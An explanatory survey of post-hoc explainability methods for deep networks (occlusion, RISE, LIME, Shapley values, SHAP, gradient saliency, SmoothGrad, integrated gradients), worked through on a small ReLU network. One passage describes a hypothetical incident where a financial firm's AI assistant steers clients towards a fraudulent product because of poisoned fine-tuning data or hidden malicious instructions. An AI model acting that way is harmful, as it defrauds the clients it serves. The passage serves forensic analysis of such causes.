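# Black-box explainability methods and their limits for post-hoc analysis of deep networks

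## What does it mean to explain a network after it has been trained?

Post-hoc explanation methods try to account for a trained machine-learning model's behaviour without changing the model. Most of this work concerns neural networks, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. If a network labels a photograph "boat", a typical explanation marks the pixels that contributed most to that label. Researchers call each pixel's score an attribution and the heatmap of these scores a saliency map. Other explanations describe what a single neuron responds to or identify the training examples that influenced a prediction.

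People usually want to explain a trained network because they doubt how it reaches its good test results. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of tissue images used for medical diagnosis. These images contain artefacts, for instance from poor image quality, that are unrelated to disease but may correlate with it in a small dataset. A network can then score well by relying on the artefacts. If an explanation exposed this, doctors would know before they used the system on patients.

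### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, into one or more output scores. It consists of units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. A network's depth is the number of layers between input and output, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it.

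One network is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x1, x2) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron as a test case for explanation methods. The hidden neuron gives each input a weight of -1, adds a bias of 1 and applies ReLU. The output neuron multiplies the result by -1 and adds 1. For the input (0, 0), the hidden activation is 1 and the output is 0. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neuron's sum is -1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 1. When both inputs are zero or positive, the network outputs their sum, capped at 1. All the difficulty in explaining this network comes from the ReLU, because without nonlinear steps, a stack of layers of any depth would reduce to one linear formula.

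The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. At (0.2, 0.3) the small network outputs 0.5. Raising x1 to 0.3 raises the output to 0.6, so the rate for x1 is 1. The rate for x2 is also 1. Software computes all these rates together by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus at each layer, working backwards from the output.

Training uses the same procedure for another purpose. Starting from random weights, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating these steps many times is called stochastic gradient descent. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Running the trained network on an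 input, with its weights fixed, is called inference. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas an explanation of one prediction uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

### Two meanings of "black box"

Researchers use "black box" for both a kind of model and a kind of access to a model, and the two meanings are easy to mix up.

A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because it is proprietary. A deep network whose weights anyone can download is therefore still a black box, because having the weights does not make them intelligible.

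The term "black-box access" comes from security and software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define it as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the ability to inspect the weights, activations and gradients, and to fine-tune the model (train it further on new data).

Many methods for explaining black-box models need access to the model's internals. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write that they want to characterise a model's "blackbox behavior" without elucidating its inner workings. Yet one of their main techniques, relevance propagation, requires access to every layer in order to pass the output score backwards through the network. The phrase is defensible as a description of their goal,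 since the explanation they want relates outputs to inputs, but it is misleading when applied to the tools. "Query-only method" is a clearer name for a technique that uses only inputs and outputs, and only some of the well-known families of methods qualify.

| Family | What the investigator does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Hides part of the input and records the change in the output | Queries |
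| LIME, Shapley-value sampling | Runs many altered inputs, then fits a simple model to the outputs or averages the changes | Queries |
| Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | Computes the gradient of the output at one or more inputs | Gradients, so normally the weights |
| Grad-CAM | Combines a late layer's activations with gradients | Activations and gradients |
| Relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | Passes a score back from the output, layer by layer | Weights and activations throughout |
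| Activation maximisation | Searches for an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron | Usually gradients for that neuron |
| Component attribution | Alters a neuron or layer and records the effect | Ability to read and overwrite activations |
| Analysis across training | Repeats a measurement on saved copies of the network | Checkpoints |
| Data attribution | Scores training examples by their effect on a prediction | Training data, plus gradients or the means to retrain |

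Querying a network and computing its gradients differ partly in how much computation they take. An investigator without access to the weights can estimate a gradient by changing each input feature slightly, one at a time, and querying the network again. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that takes at least 50,176 queries. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of methods that an investigator with the weights can get the whole gradient from one backward pass, however many pixels there are.

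The terms for intermediate access are less settled. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean partial access to a model's internals, such as some of its activations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for an investigator who has logs, prompts and other records of a system in use but not its weights. They also count training data as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues put it in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

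### Faithful and plausible explanations

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly, such as a short list of if-then rules or a linear score with a few meaningful terms. Researchers call such models interpretable by design, and Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on them. However, Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many features may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

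An opaque model has to be explained by a second procedure outside it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that the explanation is therefore an output of that procedure rather than of the model, so it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation agrees with what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They describe a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then gives reasons for another component's decisions. Its reasons will tend to sound right because people wrote the originals, but they may not match the computation behind the decision.

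An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs accurately and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, in a population where both correlate with race. A second model could reproduce most of those predictions from race, and someone might then offer race as the explanation. That explanation would be false, because the first model doesn't use race.

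Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. They use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Resemblance to human judgement is easier to measure. Stefani and colleagues compared saliency maps from three types of image network with eye-tracking records of people viewing the same pictures. A close match shows that the map resembles human attention. But a network might identify a bird from pixels that no person would look at, and a faithful map of that network would match the eye-tracking data badly.

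### One prediction, general behaviour, and how the behaviour arose

A local explanation concerns one prediction, and a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across many inputs. Activation maximisation is global when researchers use it to find the input that gives the highest possible score for "boat", a kind of prototype of the class. Samek and colleagues observe that such a prototype helps little with a doubtful case near the decision boundary, where the user wants to know which features counted for and against. Researchers can also build a global summary by averaging local attributions over a dataset, but this can hide a feature's influence. If a feature raises the score in half the cases and lowers it equally in the others, its average attribution is zero.

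Local and global explanations both describe the trained network, but they don't explain why training produced its behaviour. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish asking why a model did X on input Y from asking why it developed the behaviour at all. They consider the first question useful, for example to companies that must show compliance, but scientifically limited. An account of the training process could apply to every model that the process produces, rather than to one set of weights.

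Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted entry in the document store the assistant draws on, or malicious instructions hidden in its input. Attribution scores on the words of a client's message might show which words the recommendation depended on without showing which of these causes was responsible. The company that trained the model can test whether the behaviour comes from the fine-tuning data, but an outside regulator who can only send queries has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with much lower confidence.

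Researchers approach this historical question in two main ways. The first is to apply the same analysis to a series of checkpoints. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to embryology, and the study of a finished network to anatomy. The second is data attribution, which links behaviour to particular training examples. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that attribution to input features, training examples and internal components relies on the same few techniques: perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. The results are still not interchangeable, because a pixel's score concerns a change to the input and a training image's score concerns a change to the training set, even though both may be computed from gradients.

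Naomi Saphra argues for studying how networks develop during training. "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," she told Quanta Magazine (2025), adapting a well-known remark about biology and evolution. In her earlier essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she writes that a structure in a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. A vestigial structure served some purpose early in training but no longer does, and an analyst who sees only the finished network may mistake it for a working part. Saphra acknowledges that causal claims still require interventions, and that simple findings, such as that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present, need no history.

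### Dividing credit between two inputs

For a linear model, attribution is arithmetic. If the score is 3x1 - 2x2 and the input is (2, 1), the first feature contributes 6 and the second contributes -2, for a total of 4. This assumes that a value of zero means "absent". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes the assumption explicit for networks in general. Given a network F, an input x and a baseline x', an attribution is a list of numbers (a1, ..., an), where each ai is the contribution of feature i to the prediction F(x), relative to the baseline.

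The baseline is there because people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues call the baseline a "reference" and leave users to choose it using their knowledge of the subject. For handwritten digits, they used an all-zero image, which matches the background. For DNA sequences, they used either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence.

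In the small network above, the output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). How should the credit for that 1 be split between x1 and x2? They play identical roles in the formula, which suggests equal shares. But either alone would have brought the output to 1, so neither was necessary, and it is not obvious that any pair of numbers captures that. Every weight in this network is known, so if two methods divide the credit differently, the cause must be how the methods define a contribution, not missing information about the network.

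### The claim that depth makes explanations worse

The common claim that post-hoc methods lose value as networks deepen can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning need not support the others. Samek and colleagues' version is that quantities that are simple to obtain for a nearly linear model become harder to compute, and to estimate reliably, in a deep network.

Calling a saliency map unreliable may mean that it is noisy. In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between two nearly identical images, and a saliency map built on it will change too. But a noisy map can still be faithful to the network. If the function itself is that jagged, a jagged map of its gradient is accurate, and a smooth, stable map could misdescribe the computation.

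Each query and backward pass takes longer in a deeper network because it has to go through more layers. But the number of queries needed for pixel-by-pixel occlusion depends on the number of pixels. The exact Shapley value shares credit among features by considering every subset of them, so the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of features, whatever the network's depth.

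Depth can also limit what a person learns from an explanation. A saliency map for a 224-by-224 image has 50,176 scores whether the network has five layers or five hundred, so the same number of scores has to summarize far more computation in the deeper network. As Rudin argues about saliency maps, a user can know which part of an image mattered without knowing what the network did with it. A map could be stable, faithful and take little compute to produce, yet still omit more of the network's computation as layers are added.

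Comparing existing networks does not isolate the effect of depth well, because deeper networks usually also have more weights and often a different design. If a 50-layer network yields worse maps than an 8-layer one, the extra layers are only one possible reason.

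## What can be learned by changing the input and watching the output?

An investigator who cannot see a network's weights can still change an input, run the network again and compare the two outputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods are based on this idea. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they track, and how they turn the results into scores. The paper connects the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of finding a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect.

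### Occlusion: removing one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier recognised the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, lettering on the car produced the strongest activations in the fifth layer, but the output depended most on the wheel.

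This procedure is called occlusion. The score for patch i is the drop in output when the investigator replaces that patch:

Ri = f(x) - f(x with patch i replaced)

The number of queries depends on the step size. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-by-64 square that moved 8 pixels at a time. On a 224-by-224 image, that gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 queries.

Occlusion can miss features that can substitute for one another. The small network from the previous section outputs the sum of its two inputs, capped at 1. At (1, 1), setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so x1 and x2 both score 0. These scores correctly measure the effect of removing one input at a time, but a reader who took them as measures of importance would wrongly conclude that the output depends on neither input.

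In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested a procedure that removed features one by one. It did badly on decision trees because changing a single feature often left the prediction unchanged. Images also contain a lot of redundancy. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can usually fill in a small missing region from the pixels around it. Covering a larger square of the image hides more of the redundant evidence but gives a coarser map.

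### RISE: hiding many parts at random

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) deals with redundancy by hiding many regions at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the average output over all masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(pixel) = E[ f(image × mask) | the mask leaves the pixel visible ]

To estimate how much each pixel matters to the network's output, the investigator multiplies the image by thousands of random masks, runs the network on each masked image, and averages the masks, weighting each by the output it produced.

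Petsiuk and colleagues mask an image by switching the cells of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random, enlarging the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, and shifting it by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently would work badly, because there would be far too many possible masks and because scattered changes to single pixels can change a network's output sharply. Even the 7-by-7 grid has 2^49 settings, about 563 trillion. They sampled 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50.

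In the small network, suppose each input stays visible with probability one half. The four possible masks give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. The output is 1 whenever x1 is visible, so x1 scores 1, and so does x2. A third input that the network ignored would score 0.75, the average over all the masks. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other pixels, and a high score does not prove that the pixel contributed anything.

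Petsiuk and colleagues compared methods by blanking out pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the class probability fell. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME (described below) 0.122 and the sliding square 0.142, where lower is better. But RISE used 8,000 samples and LIME used 1,000, so some of the difference between them may come from the extra samples. The original RISE paper includes failures in which background noise remains, partly because the sample covers so few of the possible masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, nevertheless describes RISE maps as smooth and noise-free.

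### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates the network around one input with a model simple enough to read. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels ("superpixels").
2. Make many altered copies by removing random sets of parts, and run the network on each copy.
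3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which parts are present. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πx(z) (f(z) - g(z'))²

Here z is an altered copy, z' is its list of present and absent parts, and πx(z) is its weight. Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(-D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and in their experiments it limits the number of non-zero coefficients to a fixed maximum, often ten.

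The LIME paper describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME exposed a problem that the accuracy figure had not, by giving high weights to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

For the small network, the on/off inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If a linear model is fitted to these points with equal weights, its slope for x1 is 0.5, because the average output is 1 when x1 is on and 0.5 when it is off. The slope for x2 is the same, and the intercept is 0.25. At (1, 1) the linear model predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25, but the network outputs 1. No linear model fits all four points exactly, and this one is off by 0.25 at each of them.

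Weighting copies by closeness changes the slopes. Suppose each removed input cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, so the weights are 1 for (1, 1), 1/4 for the two copies with one input removed, and 1/16 for (0, 0). The slopes fall to 0.2, the intercept rises to 0.64, and the prediction at (1, 1) is 1.04. As the weighting becomes more local, the slopes approach zero, which is the occlusion result. LIME's slope for each input can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, depending on σ, and nothing in the network determines the right value of σ.

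### Shapley values: averaging over every order

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To explain a prediction, researchers treat features as players. The payoff v(S) is the network's output when only the features in the set S are present, minus its output when none are.

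Start with no features present and add them one at a time, in a random order. Each feature's Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment it joins. With n features in total, this is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those features joined before i.

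The small network's two inputs, x1 and x2, can be added in two orders. In either order, the first input raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input's average contribution is 0.5.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list four axioms that together single out this rule:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff with all features present.
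- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if they make the same difference to every set that contains neither.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Linearity: if a payoff function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives Shapley's original three axioms, the first of which covers both efficiency and dummy.

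The small network shows why the axioms allow only one attribution. Its payoff is the sum of the payoffs of two games minus that of a third. The first game has a payoff of 1 if x1 is present, the second has a payoff of 1 if x2 is present, and the third has a payoff of 1 only if both are. Dummy and efficiency assign 1 to x1 in the first game and 1 to x2 in the second. In the third, symmetry and efficiency assign 0.5 to each. By linearity, x1 gets 1 + 0 - 0.5 = 0.5, and so does x2. The general proof works the same way, because every payoff function is a weighted sum of games whose payoff is 1 if all the inputs in a given set are present and 0 otherwise.

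However, the scores from a unique rule can still leave out what a user wants to know. Sarpong and Commey work through the function x1 × x2, in which neither input has any effect without the other. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are again 0.5 and 0.5, so a network that needs both inputs gets the same explanation as one that needs only one. Removing one input at a time does distinguish them, with scores of 1 and 1 for the product and 0 and 0 for the capped sum. Within Shapley's framework, the remedy is to score pairs of features as well. One such extension, the Shapley-Taylor index, gives the pair +1 for the product and -1 for the capped sum.

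### SHAP and its approximations

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought LIME and Shapley values together under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It considers all explanations that consist of a constant plus one score for each feature present, and proves that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the constant and the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every set of features. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these conditions, and the prediction of 1.25 above breaks the first.

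Their Kernel SHAP method keeps LIME's regression but replaces the distance-based weights. With M features, a set of size s gets the weight

(M - 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M - s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets count most. With ten features, a set of one feature gets a weight of 0.1 and a set of five gets about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted model has to match the network exactly at both. For the small network, this forces the intercept to 0 and the two slopes to add up to 1. The remaining error is smallest when both slopes are 0.5, which are the Shapley values. The model is now exact at (1, 1), but it predicts 0.5 at (1, 0), where the true output is 1.

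| Method, at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 | none |
| RISE, each input visible half the time | 1 | 1 | none |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Linear fit, weight quartered per removal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Shapley value, Kernel SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every row uses the same four outputs of the same network. Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share a definition of absence and a sampling scheme.

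### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". An investigator can search for such a change using queries alone, usually looking for the smallest one that works.

Suppose the small network accepts an input when its output is at least 0.5. Starting from (1, 1), reducing either input alone to zero does not change the decision. To change it, their sum has to fall by slightly more than 1.5, for example by lowering both to just under 0.25, or x1 to 0 and x2 to just under 0.5. The search shows that the inputs can replace each other, which Shapley values hide, but it leaves the user with many equally small changes to choose from.

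For images, the smallest change that alters the output may be useless as an explanation. Samek and colleagues show that an image with no meaningful visible difference from the original can produce a very different output. A search that minimises only the size of the change may well find such an image, so it also needs to require that the result be realistic.

### The number of queries

With 20 features, an exact Shapley value needs the output for 2^20, or 1,048,576, sets of features, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible with more than 20 features. Researchers usually sample random feature orders and average the results instead. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. In the small network, a random order gives x1 a credit of either 0 or 1, so the standard error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.025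 after 400. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer queries than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately by sampling.

LIME's explanations also depend on which altered copies of the input it draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty, since an explanation meant to establish trust in a model may itself be untrustworthy. Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing the number of samples, the random seeds and an estimate of the variance with every sampled attribution. Drawing more samples reduces the sampling error but does not correct a badly chosen σ or baseline.

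### The grouping of pixels

Grouping pixels reduces the number of features and determines what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The presence or absence of superpixels can't explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixel boundaries may not match the regions a network uses. RISE avoids fixed boundaries by shifting its grid at random, but a 7-by-7 grid is still coarse, and RISE's maps are noisier when objects in a picture vary in size.

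No single grouping of input features suits every model. An investigator can try several and check whether the conclusion holds, although scores for pixels, patches and whole objects are not directly comparable.

### What stands in for a missing feature

A network trained on complete images cannot represent a missing pixel, so the investigator has to replace it with something. Occlusion and RISE commonly use a constant colour, LIME greys out superpixels, and Kernel SHAP usually uses values from other examples. The choice can determine the result. If the baseline for the small network is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0), the output is already 1 before any feature is added, and both Shapley values are 0. Averaging over many baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but it also means that the input is compared with a typical input rather than a single reference.

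Replacing features can also produce inputs unlike anything the network saw in training. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if a mask leaves an oval part of an image visible on a plain background, the classifier may label it "balloon" because of the mask's shape. This off-distribution problem affects every method in this section that builds artificial inputs. Blurring a region avoids sharp edges, but it may leave enough detail for the network to recognise what was there. A generative model can instead fill the gap with a plausible background, but the explanation then depends on a second model that also needs to be checked.

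For Shapley values, a principled version of this remedy exists, but researchers disagree about it. Instead of filling in absent features independently, it averages over the values they tend to take given the present features' actual values. Covert and colleagues argue that only this conditional average is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It also keeps the artificial inputs realistic.

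Conditional Shapley values can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x1 and never uses x2, but the two are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. The expected output is 0.5 when neither input is known. Learning that x2 = 1 raises it to 1, because x1 must then also be 1. At (1, 1), each input therefore gets a conditional Shapley value of 0.25. Filling in x1 independently of x2 gives 0.5 to x1 and 0 to x2, but requires running the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. The independent values faithfully describe what the model computes, while the conditional values measure how informative each feature is about the output. A user who wants to know whether a lender's model uses a particular column needs the independent values, although some of the queries used to calculate them are unrealistic.

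A model's builder can also make these explanations misleading, so an outside auditor should not treat them as sufficient evidence of how the model behaves.

### Why extra layers leave the procedure unchanged

None of these procedures refers to layers, so an investigator can apply the same 8,000 masks to a network of any depth. Samek and colleagues note that LIME avoids some of the difficulties of deep networks because it uses no gradients. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the input, whereas removing a feature is usually a large change. For example, the gradient of x + 0.01 sin(1000x) varies between -9 and 11, but moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by between 0.99 and 1.01. Small, rapid variations in the output can therefore make a gradient unreliable while barely affecting an occlusion score. They also have less effect on integrated gradients, which averages gradients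 along a path from the baseline to the input.

Estimating Shapley values to a given precision takes more samples when the effect of one feature depends heavily on the others, because the credit each feature gets then varies with the order in which features are added. If the function is a plain sum of separate effects, every order gives the same values, so a single order is enough. LIME's linear model may fit badly however many samples it has. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the error of the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

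Depth could still matter indirectly if deeper networks compute more irregular functions. After experimenting, Petsiuk and colleagues used twice as many masks for the 50-layer ResNet50 as for the 16-layer VGG16. This is consistent with an effect of depth, but the two networks also differ in other aspects of their design.

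## How do methods trace a prediction back through the layers?

An investigator who has a network's weights can replace thousands of queries with one or a few backward passes. Backward-pass methods start from an output score and work back through the layers until every input feature has a number. Depending on the method, that number is either a sensitivity, which is the gradient of the score with respect to the feature, or a share, which is the part of the score's difference from a baseline that came from the feature. Users often confuse the two.

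Shares and sensitivities differ even in a linear model. In the earlier example, 3x1 - 2x2 at (2, 1), the shares are 6 and -2, but the sensitivities are 3 and -2. Sensitivities also depend on units. Converting x1 from metres to centimetres reduces its sensitivity from 3 to 0.03 but leaves its share at 6.

### The plain gradient and saturation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated a class score S near a particular image I0 with a linear function:

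S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0

Each pixel's weight in w is its gradient. The saliency map shows the absolute value of that gradient, taking the largest value across the three colour channels for each pixel. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. Because the map uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

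"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used saliency maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. A map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so the paper extended the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike this method, was trained on object locations.

The small network from the previous sections, f(x1, x2) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x1 - x2), shows where the gradient misleads. At (1, 1), the hidden neuron's sum is -1, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is 0 for both features. This is correct as a measure of sensitivity, since nudging either input leaves the output at 1, but it would be wrong as a measure of each feature's share, because the two inputs together raise the output from 0 to 1. When the output has stopped responding to the features that raised it, it is called saturated.

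Sundararajan and colleagues turned this complaint into an axiom, Sensitivity(a), which the plain gradient violates. If an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives a first estimate of its share:

ai = xi × ∂f/∂xi

For a linear model with no bias, these scores add up to the output. They also do in the small network at (0.2, 0.3), where the scores are 0.2 and 0.3 and the output is 0.5. At (1, 1) both scores are still 0, because each input is multiplied by a zero gradient.

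Shrikumar and colleagues show that this method implicitly uses a baseline of zero and that its scores can jump when the input changes only slightly. For example, if a neuron outputs ReLU(x - 10), the output and the score are both 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but x gets a score of 10.01 and the bias gets -10. In their tests on simulated DNA, such jumps gave some weak matches to a sequence pattern far too much importance.

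### SmoothGrad: averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

ai = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xi at x + εk, where each εk is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The result is an average sensitivity over a neighbourhood. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), shows that the same averaging can be applied to maps from other gradient-based methods.

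With enough noisy copies, each feature's score in the small network at (1, 1) equals the probability that the noise brings the sum of the inputs below 1. That probability is about one in a million for σ = 0.15, 0.08 for σ = 0.5 and 0.24 for σ = 1. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), σ is usually set to between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values. If inputs to the small network range from 0 to 1, noise that small almost never brings the sum below 1, where the features affect the output.

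Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that too little noise leaves the map speckled, while too much makes it irrelevant to the image. Some noisy copies also contain impossible pixel values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these values add noise to the map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

Sarpong and Commey show that the average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network, whose output at each point is the original network's average output over the noise. A smooth map may therefore describe the blurred version well but the original network less well. If the software averages absolute values instead, as some versions do, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed function.

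### Integrated gradients: adding up the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by starting at a baseline x' and following a straight line to the input x. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line and multiplies it by the change in the feature:

ai = (xi - x'i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi at x' + α(x - x') dα, for α from 0 to 1

In the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). When α is below 0.5, the inputs sum to less than 1, so the ReLU is on and both gradients are 1. When α is above 0.5, both gradients are 0. Each gradient averages 0.5 along the line and each feature changes by 1, so each feature gets a score of 0.5.

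The scores add up to f(x) - f(x'), which here is 1. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's rate of change. Adding up these rates along the line gives the total change in output, and integrated gradients keeps each feature's part separate. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) observes that completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. For example, a score of 0.5 means that the method attributes half a unit of the change in output to that feature.

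Software approximates the integral with a sum. With five steps in the small network, the gradient is 1 at α = 0.2 and 0.4, but 0 at α = 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so each feature scores 0.4. The total is 0.8 when it should be 1, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total this way and found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5% of the correct value. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000 steps because the function was highly non-linear.

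#### The other axioms

Three of the axioms match Shapley's: completeness corresponds to efficiency, and linearity and dummy carry over directly. Completeness also implies Sensitivity(a), because if only one feature has changed, it has to account for the whole change in output. The others are more specific to networks:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, even if their weights differ.
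- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.
- Affine scale invariance: if someone changes a feature's units or zero point and adjusts the model to match, the scores stay the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) includes this one in its list.

Many other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy completeness. In the small network, a path that changes one input at a time gives all the credit to the input that changes first. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry for every function.

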